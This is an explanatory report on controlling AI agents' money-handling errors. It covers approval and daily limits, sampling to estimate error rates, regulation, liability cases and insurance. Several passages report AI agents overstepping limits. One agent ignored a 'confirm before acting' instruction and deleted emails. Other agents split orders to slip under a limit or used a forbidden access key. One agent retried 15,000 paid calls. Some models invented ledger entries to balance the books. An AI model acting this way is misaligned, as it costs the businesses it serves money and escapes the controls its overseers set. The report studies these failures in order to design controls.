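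But an error that empties the account occurs in 1.5 of every 100,000 payments. At 10,000 payments a year, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − 0.000015)^10,000, or about 14%, in one year and about 53% over five years. A company that would have to close after losing $20,000 can't recover the loss through savings in later years.

The business can instead set an approval limit, an amount above which a payment needs approval from a person or a separate system. Suppose the limit is $1,000, 200 payments a year exceed it, and each careful approval costs $5, for a total of $1,000 a year. The limit always stops a payment that would empty the account. If the approver catches 80% of such errors, this prevents average losses of 0.15 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $2,400 a year.

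In this case the limit saves more than it costs, but it could be worth having even if it didn't, just as people pay more to insure a building than they lose to fire on average. The business also doesn't need to know how often the disaster happens to use the limit. At one in about 67,000 payments, it would wait almost seven years on average to see the disaster once, so it can't estimate p from its own records. If the business could take the money back, it could wait for the error and then correct it, but an irreversible action can only be stopped beforehand.

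### A transfer 1,000 times too large

An agent that means to send $300 but gets the decimal places wrong might send $300,000. A $1,000 limit stops this transfer if the payment software calculates the dollar value itself. The agent Lobstar Wilde mistook its entire holding for the $300 of tokens it had just bought, so a limit applied to the agent's own figure would have let the transfer through.

The same limit misses smaller versions of the error. If the agent means to send $0.80 and sends $800, or means to send $90 and sends $900, the payment passes. An approval limit caps what a single error can cost but doesn't detect errors as such.

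A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. An agent that makes 40 payments a day under a $1,000 limit can send up to $40,000 before anyone looks at the day's records. The business therefore needs a daily limit too. It could set this at the amount it can afford to lose before the next review, say $3,000, and have the software refuse any payment that would take the day's total above that.

### How many figures to sample

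The cost rule needs an estimate of p, which a business can get by checking a random sample of its agent's figures against their sources. If the true error rate is 1%, each randomly chosen figure is correct with probability 0.99, and n figures are all correct with probability 0.99^n. For n = 299:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

If the error rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 299 figures would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. A business that finds no errors in 299 figures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. With 298 figures the probability is just over 5%, so 299 is the smallest sample that is enough. With the same confidence, a sample of n figures without an error puts the rate below about 3/n. A business would need about 3,000 such figures to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 200,000 to show that fewer than one payment in 67,000 would empty the account.

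Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only about 22% of the time, because a single error among the 299 figures means failure. A business that wants to allow for one error has to plan for a sample of 473 from the start. It shouldn't begin with 299 and add more figures whenever it finds an error, because giving the agent extra chances to pass weakens the 95% guarantee.

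When an agent produces a large number of figures, the total has little effect on how many need to be checked. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, the Australian standard for auditors, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. An agent that sends 100,000 quotes a year doesn't need a much larger sample than one that sends 10,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewer recognises every one. The agents in the memo study often repeated an error within the same memo, so a business should sample figures from many different documents. If the reviewer can find only 60% of errors, a clean sample shows that the rate of detectable errors is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.67%. A sample is also weak evidence about future errors if the business changes the model, its instructions or its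 data sources.

When a sample contains errors, the next step is to look for what they have in common. AUASB suggests that auditors who find a common feature, such as a product line or period, may extend their checks to every item that shares it. This is especially useful with agents. If the shop's agent used the plain cube's price for the engraved one in one quote, it may have done the same in every quote that week.

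### Sampling dollars instead of payments

A sample of payments can miss nearly all of the money, so auditors often use monetary-unit sampling. They treat every dollar as a separate unit, select some of the dollars, and check the payments that contain them. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains that this makes a $1,000 item four times as likely to be selected as a $250 one.

Suppose an agent made 1,000 payments in a month, totaling $100,000. An auditor could check 50 payments at random. Or the auditor could line up all the dollars, pick one of the first 2,000 at random, and then pick every 2,000th dollar after that.

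| Size of payment | Number of payments | Total value | Chance of selection, 50 random payments | Chance of selection, every 2,000th dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 900 | $18,000 | 5% | 1% |
| $200 | 90 | $18,000 | 5% | 10% |
| $6,400 | 10 | $64,000 | 5% | 100% |

The random sample would miss all ten large payments about 60% of the time, although they account for 64% of the money. Selecting by dollar would always include all ten. The auditor would also check about 28 payments instead of 50, because several of the selected dollars fall in the same large payment.

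The earlier calculation also applies to dollars. If an auditor draws 299 dollars at random and all of them belong to correct payments, the business can be 95% confident that incorrect payments make up less than 1% of the money paid out.

This method is good at finding amounts that are too high but often misses those that are too low. A cube sold for $10.65 is less likely to be selected than one sold for $68, and a cube that the agent gave away cannot be selected because its sale amount is zero. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* notes that auditors usually exclude zero and negative balances and test them separately, particularly where there are refunds or write-offs. A shop whose agent tends to quote too little would do better to apply the method to what the goods cost than to what customers paid.

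### From a trial to small payments

Sampling also helps a business decide when to give an agent more freedom. Maik Taro Wehmeyer runs Taktile, a company that sells decision software to financial firms. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), he says banks and insurers often start with a narrow group of simple cases and let more go through automatically as the agent proves accurate. Taktile benefits when firms adopt this approach, but starting small makes sense because early mistakes then cost little.

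The safest start is a read-only trial, in which the agent can look at records but can't change them or send anything. Wehmeyer suggests testing on past cases whose correct outcome is known. The engraving shop could use 299 old orders. At $2 each for model fees and the owner's time, the trial would cost about $600, plus whatever the shop loses by waiting.

A trial may not show how an agent will behave if the real work differs from the test. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tested an agent on a dummy inbox before using it on the real one, with the instruction to "confirm before acting". The real inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction and began deleting emails, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. A trial should use as much data as the real job and include old price lists as well as current ones.

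Next, the agent can propose actions that a person carries out. This takes nearly as much attention as doing the work by hand. Forty quotes a day at two minutes each take 80 minutes. The business can track how often the person corrects the agent, which Wehmeyer calls the override rate. A falling rate may mean that the agent is improving or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Planting a few known errors would help the business tell which.

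After that, the agent can act alone within small limits. The drawback is that customers who want large orders have to wait for approval. A common failure is that the agent splits an order to fit the limit. For example, an agent with a $1,000 limit that needs $2,400 of stock can place three orders of $800. It can do this without meaning to evade the limit, since smaller orders may look like the way to finish the task if the software rejects the full order with an error message. A limit on the total per supplier and per day prevents this, as long as the software adds up the orders of all the business's agents.

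A limit also fails if it exists only as an instruction to the agent. Improvado, a software company, says its agents spent $1,768 in one night using an access key for a paid service that they had been told not to touch. The agents had run into an obstacle, found the key and carried on. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises firms to keep approval requirements and business rules independent of the model's recommendations.

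In practice, this means enforcing the limit at the point of payment. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the agent tries to buy one anyway, the shop may accept the purchase because the customer gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider sign a record of what the customer has allowed for this task, and that the shop check the purchase against it. If the agent hands the job to another agent, the original limit still applies. A bank transfer could require fresh confirmation even when the agent has standing access.

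### A second pair of eyes and a second set of books

Someone other than the agent has to approve any action above the limit. This takes the approver's time and delays the action, and the delay can be long if a payment comes up on a Friday evening. Reading only the agent's summary adds little, so for a payment to a supplier, the approver should open the invoice and check its amount and account number against the payment.

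Reconciling the agent's records with the bank statement every day covers the payments that nobody approved individually. If this takes 15 minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $7.50 a day. It misses a payment for the wrong amount if the agent recorded the same wrong amount. Because the check happens after payment, an error can also repeat for up to a day. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes a few payments an hour, but some agents work much faster.

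### The agent that kept trying

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September 2026 by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes one such case, in which an AI agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) drew on that article to retell the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

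Churchill reports that an agent at an unnamed global financial-services company was investigating anomalies in the accounting ledger when it came across a corrupted null value, an entry that normally marks missing data. The agent called a formatting tool to fix the record. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

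One bad value started the incident, but the loss grew because nothing stopped the agent from retrying. No attacker was involved, and the charges didn't come from a wrong price or payment, so this isn't the usual kind of loss from an unverified figure. The $50,000 covers only the cloud charges, and Churchill gives no cost for the disrupted transactions.

The company needed software outside the agent that counted its actions and automatically blocked any more once they reached a set total. The 15,000 calls averaged about $3.33 each, so a halt after 200 calls would have kept the charges to about $667. A halt after five failed attempts on the same record would probably also have stopped the agent early, although each attempt set off a burst of calls. An approval limit on individual actions would not have helped, because the average call was far below any sensible limit, and daily reconciliation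 would have come too late.

Churchill argues that a business needs a spending limit that stops the agent, because a spending report arrives after the money is gone. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A limit based on billing data could therefore take effect a day late for an agent that spends more than $800 a minute. Morales, in Tom's Hardware, describes a Google Cloud customer who was billed $18,000 despite setting a $7 budget and having a $1,400 spending cap. An attacker using an exposed key caused those charges, but a runaway agent could also overspend before a slow cap takes effect.

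Automatic halts can also cost money. A limit of 20 orders an hour will stop the shop's agent during a Christmas rush, and sales may wait until someone restarts it. A halt can also interrupt the agent between sending a payment and recording it. If the agent restarts from its own records, it may pay twice, so someone should compare those records with the bank's first.

### Undoing the damage

When the other controls fail, the business can try to reverse the action, which is much easier if it has prepared. It can copy each database entry before the agent changes it, buy from suppliers that accept returns, and hold outgoing payments for a day. These measures require extra storage, may raise purchase costs, and delay payments to suppliers by a day.

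Checking is worth less when a mistaken payment can be recovered. Suppose an agent sends an entire payment to the wrong account, and the business can usually recover 90% of the money. The loss, L, is then a tenth of the payment, so the earlier $0.50 check breaks even at a payment of $416.67 instead of $41.67.

Undoing an agent's action fails when the other party has already spent the money, used the goods or relied on the price. A shop can quickly correct the $45 price in its database, but the customer still knows what they were quoted. Good records may show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but the business may still recover nothing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for instance, can record the limits that a customer approved, but as Luitel points out, it doesn't decide who bears the loss.

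## Who has to check an agent's figures, and who pays when they are wrong?

No general law in the United States, the EU or the UK seems to require a business to check its AI agent's figures. Some older rules do cover those figures, because they apply to a bank's models, a listed company's books or a broker's orders no matter what produced the numbers.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they check | What they record | Status |
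|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, 2011 | Banks | Each model's method, inputs and results, through independent reviewers | How the model works and what the reviewers found | Guidance, withdrawn in April 2026 |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Much the same, but not for generative AI or agents | Much the same | Guidance |
| US accounting-control rules | Listed companies | That managers authorised each transaction, and that recorded assets match real ones | Accurate books, and evidence for a yearly assessment of controls | Law |
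| FINRA's supervision rules | US brokerage firms | The firm's work and messages, including an agent's | Business records and communications | Binding on members |
| US market access rule | Brokers that send orders to exchanges | The price and size of each order before it goes out | The controls and a yearly review of them | Law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and users of systems such as credit scoring | Accuracy, with people able to intervene | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Law |
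| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that choose to follow it | Risky actions, before the agent takes them | What the agent did | Guidance |

None of these covers the engraving shop unless it chooses to follow Singapore's framework. The shop's main reason to check its quotes is that it may have to honour them.

### Independent validation at banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, covered quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as credit scores or value-at-risk figures.

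The guidance called for independent validation, generally by people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its approval. They were to check whether the method made sense, the inputs stayed accurate and the results matched later events. The bank also had to document the model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked.

This kind of review can find a wrong formula, but it covers the model and not each figure, so an agent that passed in January could still misread a price list in March. Reviewers can also approve a model despite its problems. JPMorgan's internal group approved the London Whale model, which involved manual copying, after the 2011 guidance came out.

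Regulators replaced the guidance on April 17, 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets, so a program that only adds up an agent's fees would not count as a model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

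Banks that use agents still have duties. The sentence after the exclusion, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, tells banks to let their own risk management determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors can criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. An examiner could therefore object to an agent that misstates customers' balances, but a missing validation report alone would not be enough grounds.

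The agencies also plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not yet done so on July 9, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Company books and brokers' orders

Since 1977, US securities law has required listed companies to keep accurate books. They must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that managers authorised each transaction, and must compare recorded assets with real ones at reasonable intervals, a check known as reconciliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls.

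None of this depends on who made an entry, so it applies to an agent's entries too. If an agent invented a transaction to balance the ledger, as models did in the AccountingBench test, the company's books would be inaccurate. The required comparison might not reveal the false entry, so someone would have to trace it to an invoice.

Brokerage firms answer to FINRA, the industry's own regulator, which first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA told firms to develop procedures for hallucinations and to watch for agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, 2026). The 2027 edition came out in December 2026. FINRA wants firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to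 Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

These reports are advisory. The regulator FINRA states in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its observations on agents create no new requirements and that its existing rules, which it intends to be technology neutral, still apply. A firm whose agent writes to clients must supervise and keep those messages much as it would an employee's.

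An agent can stay within its authority and still send the wrong price, so FINRA's warning about authority doesn't fully cover wrong figures. A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, addresses them more directly. Since 2010 it has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to run a range test that rejects orders before they reach the market if they exceed set limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The EU and the UK have similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm.

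### Singapore, the EU and the UK

The framework Singapore announced in January 2026 is specifically for AI agents, but it is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do, name the people responsible for it, and require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment. It also treats organisations as answerable for what their agents do.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. These include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals and pricing life or health insurance. An agent that prices shop goods or orders supplies isn't on the list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them until December 2027.

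The UK has no comparable law on AI, but its consumer law covers some of the same errors. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows fines of up to 10% of a trader's worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, including about price. If a shop's agent advertises cubes at $45 and the shop then charges $68, that could be a breach. If the shop honours the $45, it hasn't misled anyone, and the law doesn't address its loss.

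### When a company's software is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

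A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

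The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot could give information but not make payments. Still, the reasoning would apply easily to an agent, because the company chose to let software deal with its customers. A German court reached a similar result later that month. It held a business-information website responsible for falsely reporting that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets, even though software had matched the entry to the company automatically.

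Developers of AI models have been harder to hold responsible. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that its output could be wrong, and the journalist who received the accusation hadn't believed it. The ruling has little direct bearing on pricing errors, but contracts for AI models usually cap the developer's liability too, so the engraving shop would probably not recover its $574 from the company that made the model.

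Whether the shop has to deliver 40 cubes at $45 depends mainly on contract law. Once the customer accepts the quote, there is probably a contract. In many countries, a seller can get out of the contract if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. That is easier to argue for the Cybertruck that Andon Labs' vending agent added to an order for $1 than for a $45 cube.

In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader, B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software, because programs had made the trades. They found that he hadn't known of any mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to a language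 model, because nobody who built it decided how it should respond to a particular price.

### When the customer's own agent is wrong

Responsibility is less clear when people use their own agents for banking. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* told customers that from November 24, 2026 the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports firmer wording in the agreement itself, where such instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", and says the terms also cover business banking.

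Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, adds that the bank doesn't review these transactions, and that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof and stays responsible until the bank has been told. The bank says this is because customers can grant and withdraw access outside its systems, where it can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that the agent had orders to stop but carried on.

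Other banks took similar steps within a few weeks:

| Bank | What it did |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | From October 27, made customers who let in an outside AI bear all risks and losses |
| Bank of America | Warned customers on the same day not to give agents their login details |
| Citi | In November, made customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it |
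| PNC and Citizens | Changed their terms or emailed customers with a similar message |

These terms apply only as far as the law allows. For consumers in the US, the main limit is Regulation E, a federal rule. If a thief uses a lost card, a customer who reports the loss within two business days generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

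Suppose a consumer's agent sends $2,000 to a company the consumer doesn't owe. The consumer loses at most $50 if the law treats the agent like a thief, but the full $2,000 if it treats the agent like a friend who borrowed the card, unless the recipient returns the money. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents large banks that would otherwise pay, argues by analogy with the friend that the consumer may be liable. Colliander reports that neither regulators nor courts have decided the question.

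Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. A shop whose agent pays a supplier twice would have to rely on its agreement with the bank and on the supplier's honesty to get the money back.

The banks have a fair argument, since they can't see what a customer told an outside agent to do. They also have a commercial reason to keep such agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate that three large banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents moved customers to accounts paying 3%, matching that rate would cost the banks $47 billion a year. Colliander notes that Citi's new terms don't apply to the bank's own agents.

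PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that the state was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses caused by AI agents to customers.

Robinhood, a brokerage app, keeps the agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and an off switch, but the user still assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to XOOMAR. American Express, by contrast, extends its purchase protection to transactions by agents, provided that they reflect the user's verified intent, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. That condition leaves a gap if the user approved a purchase because the agent had quoted the wrong total.

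### Paying for failures in advance

Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies proposed a more general solution in April 2026. Their Agentic Risk Standard, as Lichtenberg describes it, has three layers. An escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone verifies the work. A provider that needs access to the customer's money must first post collateral. An underwriter can also agree, for a premium, to reimburse the customer if the agent fails.

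The researchers consider escrow enough for a report or a slide deck, because the customer risks little more than the fee. That seems too optimistic when the customer acts on the figures. An investor who buys shares because of a wrong memo can lose far more than the memo cost. Escrow also relies on someone to verify the work, and if they miss a wrong figure, the fee is still released.

Underwriting fits tasks like currency exchange, where the agent handles the money directly. Suppose an agent exchanges $10,000 at a time and loses all of it once in 1,000 exchanges. The average loss is $10 per exchange, so an underwriter might charge $15. If the true rate is one in 200, the average loss is $50 per exchange, $35 more than the underwriter charges.

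The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main obstacle. By the sampling calculation used earlier, it takes about 3,000 exchanges without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and a new version of the model could make that record obsolete. Failures may also happen at the same time. If 10,000 customers use the same agent and a faulty update ruins one exchange for each, the claims would total $100 million, but the premiums for those exchanges would total only $150,000. A clearinghouse, which protects an ordinary market against one trader's default, would be less useful here because the same fault could hit every account at once.

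Ordinary insurance has the same difficulty. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth rate doesn't show how many of those suits concern wrong figures. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that can't estimate a risk has good reason to exclude it, but a small business may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

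Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than it did when first assessed. A drop from 95% to 85% in a chatbot's correct answers could trigger it. The policy might not cover the errors of a chatbot that stays at 95%, even though one answer in 20 is still wrong. General liability policies mostly cover harm to other people, so even without an exclusion they wouldn't repay the shop for its own underpriced cubes.

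### Recording what the user allowed

A payment record, such as the one Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps, can at least show who authorised what. Luitel proposes also adding a short-lived reference number to the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service, so that investigators can link all three to one task. It has to be short-lived because a permanent number would let companies track the customer.

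In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to find or develop ways of verifying that a user gave an agent its authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' systems. NIST's work so far concentrates on agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources.

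Even a complete record may not help with a wrong figure. If an owner lets an agent pay a supplier up to $1,000 and the agent pays $900 on a $90 invoice, every record will show an authorised payment. To dispute it, the owner needs the invoice and a record of how the agent arrived at $900.

### Dividing the work inside a company

The company is responsible for keeping that record, whatever the law eventually decides about losses. In ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), Ian Pay, the accountancy body's head of data analytics, suggests that companies treat agents somewhat like employees, with line management, access controls and segregation of duties. Pay adds that companies can't simply copy the controls they use for people, because agents work differently.

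Each agent needs an owner, a named person who decides which accounts and data it can use and who answers for its mistakes. Without an owner, people can easily blame the software. The Financial Times reported that an AI coding assistant had disrupted one of Amazon's cloud systems for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning that the assistant had the wrong permissions, but somebody had to set those permissions in either case.

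Segregation of duties means that nobody controls a payment from start to finish. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the accounts system usually can't approve payments to that supplier, since one person with both powers could pay an invented supplier. An agent shouldn't have both powers either. A second agent on the same model is a poor substitute for a separate approver, as the manager in Project Vend showed. In a one-person business, the owner can approve the agent's payments above a set limit, which the bank can enforce.

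The approver needs a log of inputs and formulas. For a sound quote on the 40 cubes, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Quoting agent, with its model version and the name of its owner |
| Inputs | $52 from the engraved row of the supplier's live list, $6 from the carrier, 3% from the payment company's terms, each with the time of reading |
| Formula | (52 + 6) / 0.97 = $59.79 |
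| Action | Quoted $68 each, $2,720 in total |
| Check | A separate program confirmed that the price is above break-even |
| Approval | The shop's owner, before the email went out |

The software that runs the agent's tools should write this log, not the agent.

When a figure turns out to be wrong, the company also needs an incident record. For the $45 quote, the record would include the correct break-even price, the $574 loss, the cause, who noticed and how many other quotes share the fault. It should separate money lost from notional amounts. After a year, the company could use these records to estimate how often its agents are wrong and what an error costs, the numbers an underwriter would ask for.

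Few companies seem to be this well organised. ICAEW cites a survey by Monte Carlo in which 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. It also cites Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*, in which 85% of companies intended to deploy agents but only 21% had mature policies for governing them.

ICAEW concludes that companies without specific policies appear to be in the majority, but these percentages don't establish that, because a company can have a policy that isn't mature, or have one and still feel unprepared. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI, and Deloitte sells advice on governing it, so both benefit if companies feel behind. Neither percentage shows how many companies have a named owner for each agent, a separate approver or a log of the inputs behind its figures.
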